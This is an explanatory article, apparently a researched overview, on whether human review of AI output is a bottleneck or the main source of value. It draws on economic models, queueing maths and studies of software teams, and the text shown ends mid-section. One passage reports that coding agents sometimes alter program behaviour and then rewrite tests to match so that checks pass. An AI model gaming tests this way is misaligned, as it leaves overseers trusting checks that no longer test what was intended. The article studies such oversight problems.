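# Human Review of AI Output: Bottleneck or Main Source of Value

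## Directing, producing and checking work done with AI

Human review of AI output means checking AI-generated work, such as a draft, a diagnosis, a contract or a piece of software, before anyone relies on it. The reviewer corrects the work if necessary, then accepts or rejects it. Editors, auditors and senior engineers did the same job long before AI, but they checked work that other people had produced at human speed. AI systems now produce many kinds of work far faster than a person can check it. Some people who study or manage such work see review as a bottleneck, while others see it as where people now add the most value.

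People also direct the work before and during production by choosing the task, stating what counts as good, planning, and changing course. Review is human work on a finished or proposed output. The two overlap, but it helps to distinguish them because much of the dispute is about how far good direction could replace review.

Most of the evidence comes from software development, where AI already writes a large share of the code and programmers' tools record who proposed, commented on and approved each change.

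### One change, four steps

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, customers of an online shop can cancel an order only by telephone, and the website's manager wants a button that lets them cancel until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

Someone first has to decide what to build. The manager decides that the button should come before the other items on the list, that the refund goes back to the card the customer paid with, and that nobody can cancel an order once part of it is on a van.

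A few years ago, a programmer might have spent a day or two building the feature. Now an engineer passes the manager's terms to a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step software tasks, including running commands and submitting changes. The agent searches the shop's code for the places where orders connect to payments, writes the button and the refund logic, runs the existing tests and fixes any failures. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared code from which the shop builds its website.

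Next, automated tests check the change, and a second AI system may leave comments. An engineer then reads the change and notices that a customer who presses the button twice in quick succession gets two refunds. She sends it back, the agent corrects it, and she approves the new version.

Finally, someone is responsible for the work. If refunds go wrong on a Saturday night, the shop calls a person. The software engineer Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that "A human owns the merge" because nobody can page a model at three in the morning or hold it responsible for what it shipped.

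Of the four steps, production is the most automated. Rojas reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) that more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher, but it is a share of pull requests and does not directly measure lines of code. AI's share can be larger within individual companies. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers still approved it.

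Both people and machines check the work. Machines have run tests on code for decades, and an agent now takes part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to company figures cited by Osmani. Agents can also help direct the work by drafting a plan or listing cases the manager forgot, but a person still has to decide what they want and answer for the change.

### Where direction runs into review

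The four steps overlap in practice, because writing a good specification completes part of the review in advance. Suppose the manager had added a line to the terms saying that a customer who presses the button twice receives one refund. The agent would have known what to build, and the same line would have served as an acceptance test. An engineer or the agent itself could have turned it into an automated check in a few minutes, and that check would have revealed the fault before anyone opened the pull request.

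Checking can also become directing. A reviewer who asks what happens to customers who paid by gift card is giving late direction, because she has found a decision that nobody made rather than a mistake in the code as specified. Osmani thinks automated reviewers are weakest here, because a model examines the code it is given and seldom flags a requirement that nobody wrote down. Review is also often when someone asks whether the shop should have built the button at all, and deciding against it at that stage wastes the most work.

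Work done before or during production counts here as direction, and work on something that already exists counts as review. People can shift a good deal of work between the two. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships dozens of changes a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans that agents follow for hours, and an automated gate checks their output. In Osmani's reading, Chen still understands why each change exists because he works that out beforehand. It is doubtful that other people could give up line-by-line review in the same way, since Chen has no large team and no old system to maintain.

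Tests written in advance also need protection. Agents sometimes change how a program behaves and then rewrite the test to match, so everything passes but the manager's original condition is no longer tested. Someone, or a fixed rule that the agent can't change, has to make sure that the test for the double refund still checks for it.

Contracts, tax returns and market reports go through the same four steps: someone sets the terms, AI drafts, someone checks the draft, and someone answers for the result. The share of work in each step may be quite different from software, though. A lawyer cannot test a clause by running it, and a company cannot recall a letter from a client as easily as it can remove a faulty button from an app. In *The Verification Shift* (2026), written for the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong think that AI can sometimes verify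 AI in formal domains, where people can define correctness precisely, but that most work in organisations depends on context and judgment. They put software design in the second group, which is a reason not to treat all software work as easy to check. AI's share of code is therefore a poor guide to its share of legal or financial work, and a poorer one to how much checking that work needs.

### Two claims about the checking

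People who complain about review point first to the speed of AI. Osmani explains that code review used to keep pace with code writing by accident, because a senior engineer could read faster than a junior could write. Agents write much faster, and human reading has not sped up to match. Review then becomes a bottleneck, the stage whose limited capacity holds down the output of the whole process. As Nick Liffen and Philip Holleran of GitHub write in *Beyond code generation* (2026), "Writing code got faster. The work around it didn't." At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, the acceleration "makes human attention the bottleneck for agent output", according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), an internal study by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues. The engineers there could not read everything their agents write even if they worked around the clock. On this view, when a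 sound change waits in a queue, some of the time AI saved is lost.

The complaint that human review holds up agents is open to question. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A late product costs money, but a waiting agent may cost almost nothing and does not necessarily make the product late. Some of the waiting also has causes other than review. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input, but an agent can wait for its next task or for an answer to a question as well as for an approval, so part of the delay comes from directing the work. Two software builders writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly say that the slow parts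 of shipping software were always product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance and release, and that faster coding piles up more unfinished work at those stages.

The opposing view is that review adds value because AI output tends to look right even when it is not. The same O'Reilly article describes code with clean formatting and consistent conventions whose problems lie in assumptions that a reader cannot see by skimming. A buyer who cannot tell a sound draft from an unsound one cannot safely use either, so the reviewer adds value by turning plausible output into something a person can act on. Fahn and Gong conclude that the valuable effort in many professional jobs has shifted from producing work to assessing it, and that firms should assign their best people to assessment. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports a similar argument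 by the business-school researchers Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. They argue that AI lowers the cost of producing work but not of judging whether it is any good, so firms will differ less in their ability to deploy AI than in their ability to stand behind what it produces. Catalini expects the profit to go to companies that can underwrite the risk. If he is right, income would also move towards people who can verify the work.

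These are more arguments than findings, and some of the people making them have a commercial stake: Deloitte sells audits and other kinds of assurance, and Anthropic sells the agents that are supposedly waiting for people. But readers can judge both claims without trusting either company, and the mechanism behind each is easy to follow.

### Why both can be true

The claims that human review is a bottleneck and that it is the main source of value mostly describe the same situation. Economists call an input a binding constraint when adding more of it raises output and adding more of anything else does not. Suppose a software shop's agents open forty pull requests a day, its one engineer can review ten, and the shop merges nothing without review. Doubling the number of agents would only lengthen the queue, while hiring a second engineer would let the shop merge twenty changes a day instead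 of ten. Because review limits the shop's output, one more hour of it is worth more to the shop than one more hour of anything else.

That reasoning assumes the rule about merging is justified, however, which is true only if review changes what happens. If one in five of the agents' changes is faulty, an engineer who catches every fault lets through eight good changes a day, not counting any that are sent back and repaired. Without review, the shop would merge 32 good changes and eight faulty ones. Review is the better policy if those eight faults do more harm than the 24 additional good changes do good, that is, if one fault does more harm than three good changes do good. A fault that pays out money twice very likely does that much harm, but an icon slightly off centre does not.

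Suppose AI produces forty changes a day for a shop that requires review before merging, and the shop's only engineer reviews ten of them but catches no faults. She passes eight good changes and two faulty ones, the same proportion as in the full forty. If that mixture is worth having, the shop should merge all forty changes without review. If it is harmful on balance, the shop should merge none. Her review helps in neither case, and it delays every change she passes. Yet hiring a second, equally inattentive engineer would still double the number of changes merged. A shortage of reviewers therefore cannot show that review is valuable, since requiring any step can make it scarce. Finding out what review is worth means comparing the results with what would have happened without it.

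### What a review can supply

The calculation above counts only errors, and catching them is the most obvious benefit of review. The value of catching errors rises with the number and severity of the faults the reviewer finds, and falls with the number of sound changes she wrongly sends back and the time everyone spends waiting. Catching errors is also the part of review that machines can most easily take over, because a double refund is the same fault whether a person or a machine finds it.

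A review can also make someone responsible for the work. When the engineer approves the button, she agrees to answer for it, and customers, colleagues and the shop's bank know whom to contact. That can be valuable even if she changes nothing, but if she approves it without reading it, she does little more than settle whom to blame. Responsibility also affects how carefully she checks. Fahn and Gong expect reviewers whom a firm rewards mainly for speed to approve work without enough scrutiny to catch errors, and reviewers who face no consequences to give the work less attention. They propose holding reviewers accountable for the errors they miss, but add that a superficial check is meaningless and that reviewers must understand the work well enough to challenge it.

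Reviewing each other's changes also taught engineers how the whole system fitted together, without anyone having to arrange it. Agents weaken this shared understanding. A human author at least understood the code, but when an agent writes it, the reviewer may be the first person to look at it, and the software has usually discarded the reasoning behind it. Suppose that a year later the shop changes its warehouse contractor. Somebody needs to know that the cancel button relies on a signal the old warehouse sent when a parcel left. An automated reviewer could have caught every fault in the original change and still left nobody at the shop who knows this. An engineer who had read the change carefully would probably remember it, even if they had found nothing wrong.

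Osmani proposes a partial fix in which the agent attaches a note to each pull request explaining the purpose of the change and which alternatives it ruled out. How much the lost knowledge matters depends on who will need it. A developer working alone on a prototype without users has nobody to share it with and can reasonably skip that part of review. A team maintaining a ten-year-old application, with members who come and go, will need it whenever someone has to change code that a departed colleague approved.

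## How the need for human review limits output

The shop in the earlier example can merge only ten of the forty pull requests its agents open each day, because its one engineer can review only ten. Economists have a more general version of this reasoning, which also covers stages where human time is scarce but not an absolute limit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) applies it to software and divides the work into six stages. Programmers write lines of code, group them into files, and save related changes as a "commit". Commits make up pull requests, pull requests make up projects, and a team packages a project into a release, the version users receive.

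### What an hour of review can clear

Every stage needs effort from people, from AI or from both. Demirer and colleagues call the amount of that effort the effective input, e, and write it as

e = B × h_p + min(a, φ × h_r)

B × h_p is the work people do themselves, where h_p is the time a developer spends producing and B is how much AI multiplies what she gets done in that time. B equals 1 without AI, and a value above 1 is augmentation. For instance, an autocomplete tool suggests the next few lines as the developer types, so she still writes the code but finishes sooner.

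The rest of the formula represents work that AI does and people check. AI produces an amount a, the developer spends time h_r reviewing it, and φ is the amount of AI output she can review per unit of time. The "min" picks the smaller of a and φh_r, the amount she can review in the time she spends. At the shop, a is forty pull requests a day, h_r is one engineer's working day and φ is ten, so the effective input is ten. Agents whose changes took half as long to check would raise it to twenty, as would a second engineer. A more reliable AI model can therefore relieve a shortage of reviewers when one that only produces output faster can't.

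If φ is finite, the stage is only partly automated, because AI output still needs some human time before anyone can use it. If φ is infinite, review takes no time, the effective input equals AI output, and the stage is fully automated.

Writing and reviewing both add to a developer's total output, so, leaving aside the price of running the AI, she should spend all her time on whichever yields more per hour. If the shop's engineer could either write one change a day by hand or review ten, she should only review. If checking an agent's change took her longer than writing it herself, the agent would be no use to her, however fast it worked.

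### How much of a gain reaches the next stage

Each stage combines its own effective input with the output of the stage before. Output depends on how well abundant code can make up for a shortage of people to assemble and check it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, one input is a poor substitute for the other, so the scarce one limits output. When σ is zero, the two must be combined in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

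Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is how Demirer and colleagues calculate pass-through, or how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next. The remaining symbol, θ, measures how heavily a stage depends on what it receives from the previous one. If θ is 0.5, receiving 1% more raises the stage's output by about 0.5%.

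With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. This example uses a θ of 0.5 only to keep the arithmetic simple. If upstream output doubles, A^ρ is one eighth and the sum in the brackets is 0.5625. Raising that sum to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, an increase of 21%. If upstream output rises tenfold, A^ρ is one thousandth, and if it rises without limit, A^ρ approaches zero. The increase is about 26% in both cases. Putting each result back into the formula gives the increase at the next stage.

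| Increase at the stage where AI enters | One stage later | Two stages later | Three stages later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 21% | 9% | 4% |
| Tenfold | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| Without limit | 26% | 10% | 5% |

On these numbers, a firm that has doubled its output of code already has most of the benefit it can get from faster coding.

Economists call this weak-link reasoning. Michael Kremer's 1993 version, the O-ring theory, is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If every part of a product has to work, one bad part wastes the effort that went into the others. Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to whole economies, where the tasks that machines cannot do hold back growth even if machines do everything else at no cost. Demirer and colleagues apply it to the successive stages of a single process.

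The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With θ still at 0.5, an unlimited rise upstream adds at most 26% to the next stage when σ is 0.25, 100% when σ is 0.5, and 700% when σ is 0.75. When σ is 1 or above, there is no ceiling. The evidence on σ is thin, however. Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced how the gains from autocomplete shrank from one stage to the next, which were about 0.25 for σ and 0.75 for θ. They used autocomplete because it directly affects only the writing of code, so any later gain must have passed through the stages in between. But they fitted the two values to five observations and assumed that neither varies between stages. They call the result suggestive and warn that figures from software may not hold in other fields.

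With θ at 0.75, more of a gain at one stage reaches later stages than in the table. An unlimited increase in code would raise the number of finished files by 59%, but releases, five stages later, by only about 9%. Doubling the number of pull requests would raise releases by about 25%, because that gain has only two more stages to pass through. A tool used near the end of the process can therefore raise final output more than a far more powerful one used at the beginning. This is one reason to expect more from coding agents than from autocomplete, since an agent working alone can produce commits and pull requests as well as code. In the model, however, people still do all the work of turning them into projects and releases.

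In a post also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the computer-science blogger at Muratbuffalo objects that software is not a conveyor belt, since a single commit may alter fifty files. The blogger prefers Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which speeding up a fraction P of a job by a factor S speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1/((1 − P) + P/S). Comparing the rise in commits with the rise in releases gives a P of about 35% for each generation of tools, close to the share of the week that the blogger thinks developers spend writing code. The other 65% limits the total gain to a little over 50%.

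Amdahl's law is the pass-through formula with σ set to 0.5 and P in place of θ, but the two calculations give different ceilings. With the values that Demirer and colleagues fitted, an unlimited rise in commits would increase releases by about 20%, less than half the increase possible under Amdahl's law. Both calculations start from the same data, so the existence of a ceiling is much better supported than any particular figure for it.

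Demirer and colleagues also hold human effort fixed, because they could not solve the formula for the case where people reallocate their time. Firms do reallocate it, for example by having programmers who no longer write code by hand review it instead. If the human effort at a stage doubles along with the work arriving from earlier stages, its output doubles too. The ceilings therefore apply to firms that have not yet reorganised, or whose reviewers have skills that their other staff lack.

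Besides review, the human effort in the formula includes coordination and design decisions, such as whether a feature belongs in the next release. A low σ is evidence that people limit output at the later stages, but it would be just as low if work never waited for reviewers, only for managers to decide what to ship.

The strongest assumption is that AI output is worthless until someone reviews it. Under this assumption, the shop's thirty unreviewed pull requests add nothing, although most of them are sound. This is close to the truth where the law requires a professional's signature, but plainly wrong for a prototype that has no users. The formula also cannot show whether review is worthwhile, because this assumption already determines the answer.

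*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI and the demand for labour, gives a more cautious formula for the share of AI output that is checked at all. If machines can do 20% of the checking and reviewers have time for half of the rest, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The formula does not show how many errors the other 40% contains or what happens to it. A firm might hold that output back, or use it unchecked and get more done at a higher risk.

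### Where the check falls when AI steps run in a row

A firm can let AI carry work through several steps and have a person check only the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is worthwhile. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She might do the first and last steps herself and leave the three in between to AI. Those three steps form a chain, and she reads the report at the end of it without separately checking the data or the analysis.

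She spends time t on each attempt, writing the request and checking the report. If any step fails, she has to try again, so her expected time is t divided by the product of the success rates of all the steps. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and AI gets each step right 90% of the time. All three steps succeed in 73% of attempts, so the chain takes her about 1.4 hours on average. Requesting and checking the three steps one by one would take 3.3 hours. At a 50% success rate, the chain would take eight hours, compared with six for the separate steps. The two methods break even at about 58%.

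Adding an AI step to a chain requires no extra checking, although it makes failure more likely. Giving a step in the middle to a person splits the chain in two, so somebody has to check AI's work at one more point. It can therefore make sense to leave a step to AI even if a person would do it better.

The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take five hours by hand or one hour per attempt with AI. AI always succeeds at five of them but succeeds only one time in ten at the others, so those are faster to do by hand. If the five easy steps come first, AI can do them all in one attempt with a single check, and the job takes 26 hours. If easy and hard steps alternate, each easy step needs its own attempt and check, and the job takes 30 hours. Demirer, Horton and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research,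 slides and examples to AI in one block before the class. A tutor needs the same kinds of material between exchanges with a student, so handing them over helps less, even if AI is equally good at producing them.

Because a chain depends on every step succeeding, a small improvement in AI can suddenly make a long chain worthwhile. In the paper's example, a job has two steps. One is short but needs a highly paid specialist and is hard for AI, and the other is long, needs little skill and is easy for AI. The quality of the AI, α, is its chance of completing a step of standard difficulty. When α is below 0.25, the firm does best without AI, at a cost of 18 units. From 0.25 to about 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and the cost falls slowly to about 12.5. Above 0.77, it is cheaper to chain the two steps and give the whole job to one less skilled worker, who checks only the final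 output. Raising α from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the cost by about 4%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it by more than half.

In terms of the earlier formula, the firm has fully automated the hard step and kept one review for the whole job. The two theories are compatible because better AI adds little while people still have to work at every stage, but much more once it is good enough for a firm to take them out of some stages.

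However, this result assumes that the worker always recognises a failure, because in the theory she repeats an attempt until it succeeds. Demirer, Horton and colleagues thus let someone with modest skills approve work that includes a step that used to need a specialist. That is reasonable if a mistake in the hard step visibly spoils the final output, as when a program crashes. It is less reasonable for the data scientist's report, which can read well even if AI drew the figures from the wrong year. If she would miss such errors, the chain saves less than the formula implies, because those errors cause problems after she has approved the work.

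The paper also looks for chains across many occupations. It combines an American database of the tasks in each job with ratings of which tasks AI could do and records of how people use Claude. The steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other. People give AI fewer of the suitable steps when these are scattered through a job, and they are more likely to give it the same kind of step in jobs where it already does the neighbouring ones. This is useful evidence from outside software, but it is indirect. The order of the steps in each job came from an AI model rather than from observing people at work, and the tests show where people use AI but don't measure whether chains save them checking.

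### How long the work waits

A shortage of reviewers also costs time, and the delay becomes serious before they reach full capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, work arrives at random at an average rate of λ items a day, and one reviewer, who can handle μ items a day on average, takes them in order of arrival. The mean time between an item's arrival and the end of its review is

1/(μ − λ)

If a reviewer can complete ten reviews a day and eight items arrive each day, an item takes half a day on average to get through review. At 9.5 arrivals a day, it takes two days. The delay quadruples when volume rises by less than a fifth, even though the reviewer is still idle 5% of the time. At 9.9 arrivals the average is ten days, and at ten or more the queue never reaches a stable length. At the shop, the backlog would grow by thirty pull requests a day until somebody changed the rule.

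The delay occurs because the workload is uneven. A reviewer can't use an idle hour on Monday to review work that arrives on Tuesday, and one who is nearly always busy has few spare hours to catch up. Real teams have several reviewers and handle urgent work first, so the formula won't predict their delays exactly, but waiting times also rise steeply near full capacity in more realistic models.

Growth can quickly use up a review team's spare capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which concerns fields where an error can do great harm, defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each takes, so increases in both compound. If volume grew by 40% a year and each item took 10% longer to check, for example because AI was taking on harder work, the load would grow by 54% a year. A team with twice the reviewers it needs today would run short in about 19 months.

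Errors that reviewers miss lengthen the queue further if the same people have to fix them later. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes these repairs in its calculation. In its main example, a task takes an hour by hand, while an AI draft takes half an hour to review. But 15% of the drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses, and each of these later takes well over two hours to fix. The average time per task still falls from 60 minutes to 51, but times become much less predictable, and a few very long jobs hold up everything behind them. If tasks arrive at half the rate the team could handle by hand, a task waits about 42 minutes before anyone starts on it, compared with 33 minutes without AI.

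That longer wait does little harm in this example because the time saved on the task itself almost exactly offsets it. But once arrivals pass about 76% of what the team could handle by hand, AI shortens the wait. At 90%, the wait falls from about five hours to about three.

AI drafting helps a team with more work than it can handle only if reviewing a draft, plus the average time spent repairing missed errors, takes less time than doing the task by hand. The speed at which AI writes the draft doesn't matter. Even when AI saves time, the team can absorb only a limited amount of extra work. With the same figures, a team that receives 10% more work than it could do by hand has to put about 61% of its tasks through AI to stop the backlog growing. If it receives 18% more, the backlog grows even if AI drafts everything.

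Bartolucci and Vivo mean their model to cover insurance claims, legal files and medical triage as well as code. Its account of waiting applies easily to these fields, since work in all of them queues for a limited number of qualified people. Whether its account of repairs applies is more doubtful. A bug usually comes back to the team that shipped it, but a mistake in a contract may surface years later at another firm, and a patient with the wrong diagnosis may go to a different hospital. In such cases somebody else deals with the reviewers' mistakes, so the reviewers' queue looks shorter than it would if those mistakes came back to them.

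Queues can also stay short because reviewers check less. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who can estimate from a quick look how likely a draft is to be wrong, and whose time on each draft delays the work behind it. They find that she should read closely only the drafts whose risk is above a threshold, and raise the threshold as the queue gets busier. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so she passes many drafts she would otherwise have read closely. A manager who looks only at waiting times would not notice the change.

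## What happened to review queues in software work

Two large studies, one of public GitHub projects and the other of several hundred firms, follow software from the first lines of code to the finished product. Both find that AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. But only the study of firms records how long reviews take, and factors other than review can also cause such a gap.

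### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tested their model of production stages on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. A fair comparison was hard to find because people often take up a new tool at the start of a busy spell, and by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been about as active in the weeks before. They then compared how much each developer's output had changed from their earlier average.

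The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, once the first burst of experimentation was over. Interactive agents edit code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents carry out a whole task unattended, then open a pull request.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
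| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible | about 30% |

With all three kinds of tool, commits rise by 180% but releases by only 30%. These totals add up estimates for different people, including some who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025. The study did not follow anyone from no AI to all three tools. The change in releases also varied widely by tool, with a 29% rise among people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and hardly any change among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

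Busy spells probably explain only a small part of the increase in code. When developers adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, their commits settled 23% above their previous level. A paid GitHub subscription without AI features had no lasting effect.

If interactive agents helped only with writing code, the elasticity of 0.25 fitted to autocomplete would imply much smaller increases in files, commits and pull requests than the table shows. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at those later stages, so the point where human work limits output is moving towards the end of the process.

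More finished software has also reached the public. Developers launched between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But in all three stores, each month's new releases together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than those of earlier months had. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

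The market for books has developed differently from the market for apps. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel on Amazon, which found that the number of new titles tripled between 2022 and 2025 and average quality fell, but readers still benefited from the combined value of many books with small readerships. Cheaper production therefore doesn't always result in a flood of products that nobody uses.

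### How much of this gap is review

In *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for MIT's business school, Eastwood blames human bottlenecks for the gap between code and releases. But the human effort in the model includes more than review, and Demirer and colleagues did not measure time spent reviewing.

Their data suggest that waiting for approval explains little of the gap. Apart from the work of autonomous agents, they collected code only from each project's main branch, the shared version into which developers merge their changes. Most of the additional code in the first two columns had therefore already passed whatever review its project required, though a one-person project may require none. The number of merged pull requests across public GitHub projects also began to grow faster than its previous trend in early 2025. If reviewers had been the main obstacle on these projects, growth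 in merges should have stalled.

Several other things could produce the same pattern. Agents tend to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the line count. The number of projects a developer works on may not rise, because someone who can now do twice as much may do it on the same project. Releases are also a poor measure of volume, because a team that issues a new version every month will still issue twelve a year even if each contains three times as many improvements.

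Deciding what to build and finding people who want it also take time. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or whether users have no attention left for them. Faster code review would solve neither problem. More careful review might improve a bad app, but it would not help if people didn't want the app.

Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks the activity of engineering teams, gives a similar list of causes for firms: gathering requirements, design decisions, code review, testing, deployment and coordination between teams. It adds that many companies still use AI for minor bugs and maintenance, where faster work does little for customers. Jellyfish has an interest in this explanation, because a firm that doesn't know where its work gets stuck is a likely buyer of its product. But the GitHub data don't contradict it, and they can't show how much of the gap is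 due to review.

### Slower approval inside firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses Jellyfish's records to measure review directly. It compares firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison is fair if the date of adoption had little to do with how a firm was already developing. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others.

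Their August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March. The November revision covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers up to August. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the revised results for firms that adopted coding agents.

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | +13.7% |
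| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

An issue is a task on a team's list, and it is resolved once its code is running in the live product. The increase in resolved issues is only borderline significant, but it is above 12%, the largest increase the data allowed in the August version. Agents may be starting to raise finished output, although the sample of firms also changed. In August, Chen and Stratton found no sign that the average issue had become larger, so bigger tasks probably don't explain why the increase is small.

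Pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took about 59% longer. By the simple formula for waiting times, if a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, just 9% more incoming pull requests will increase the average delay by 56%.

But slower approval does not explain why finished work grew less than pull requests. If every change waits half a day longer, a team still finishes as many changes each month. Slower approval would hold down the monthly total only if the queue kept growing. Suppose a team used to open and finish 100 changes a month, and now opens 136 and finishes 114. After a year, about 264 changes would be waiting, which is more than two months' work. Unless approval had already taken months, delays would have grown by far more than 56%.

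Most of the gap between pull requests and resolved issues must therefore come from something other than waiting. Reviewers may be rejecting more changes, but the other possible causes are not clearly due to reviewers. Authors may be abandoning more changes. An issue may now take several pull requests where it used to take one, perhaps because the first attempt needed repairs. Some of the extra changes may not address any issue, such as small improvements that nobody would have bothered with before.

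Review also limits output by taking time away from writing code, and this may be the larger effect. Engineers opened 36% more pull requests with 23% less coding labour, which is about 76% more per unit of labour. If they had coded as much as before at this new rate, they might have opened 76% more pull requests instead of 36%. If so, much of the output lost to review is code that was never written, so it doesn't appear in any queue. The calculation is rough, because the labour figures are estimates and the extra code would also have needed review.

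Moving more people to review is not always easy. Woodruff notes that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and concludes that a firm cannot simply buy more capacity. Newcomers can learn the code, but while they learn they add little review capacity and may take up the time of those who know it.

### What faster review might be worth

Chen and Stratton also use their model to project software output to 2031. According to Woodruff, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, which makes total output nearly three times as high as in the first case.

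These projections come from a model in which review can limit output, so they are not further evidence that review is the bottleneck. They show how much is at stake if the model is right. They also measure the amount of software produced, not its value to users, and evidence from the app stores suggests that the two can grow at very different rates. Firms might reach the higher output figure and still find that customers have little use for much of the software.

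The larger gain also depends on how review becomes faster. Woodruff fears that managers will see a number like 341.4% and approve more changes automatically or set targets for the time to merge. Better tests and smaller changes would also shorten approval times, but they speed up the check, whereas automatic approval partly removes it. A manager who watched only approval times could not tell which had happened.

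Output also depends on how much review each change needs. If agents took on harder work that needed longer review, output could fall below even the lower projection.

### Whether the slower check catches more

Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it with little scrutiny, and that what they ship breaks more often. He changed his mind after reading the revision, and now concludes that "The bottleneck is the control doing its job," because the new figures show that pull requests rose by more than a third without a significant rise in bug reports.

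There is good evidence that reviewers in these firms kept examining changes. They wrote more comments on each change, and the August version found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Review labour rose by 43%, almost exactly as much as the number of lines. This suggests that reviewers spent about as long on each line as before, which does not quite support Woodruff's view that firms responded "by reading harder". If the number of developers was steady, bug reports per pull request fell by about a quarter.

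But bug counts could have stayed stable even if the extra review caught very little. AI code may have been no worse than the code it replaced, or automated tests may have stopped most of the faults. Requests for revision don't prove that reviewers caught bugs either, because a reviewer can ask for a clearer name or a different layout in code that works. Crediting reviewers would require an estimate of how many bugs the same changes would have caused without them. Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms with and without agents doesn't provide one, because both kinds of firm review their code.

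Bug counts also miss a lot. A fault is counted only once someone notices and reports it, which may happen long after the change that caused it, and an engineer with an agent may now fix a small fault without reporting it. A count also gives a misspelt label the same weight as a bug that refunds a customer twice, and it leaves out any loss of shared knowledge about the code.

The study's most important omission is serious failures. Woodruff points out that it has no data on incidents such as outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-generated commits had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. A single interview cannot show how common this is, but one long outage can cost a firm more than hundreds of ordinary bugs. Woodruff also suspects that companies that pay to analyse their engineering work are more disciplined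 than most, so firms outside the sample may have responded less carefully.

### A company that reviewed less

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at another firm, a medium-sized software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and they reached that target ten months later. By then the company's total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

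The company coped mainly by changing who reviewed the code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

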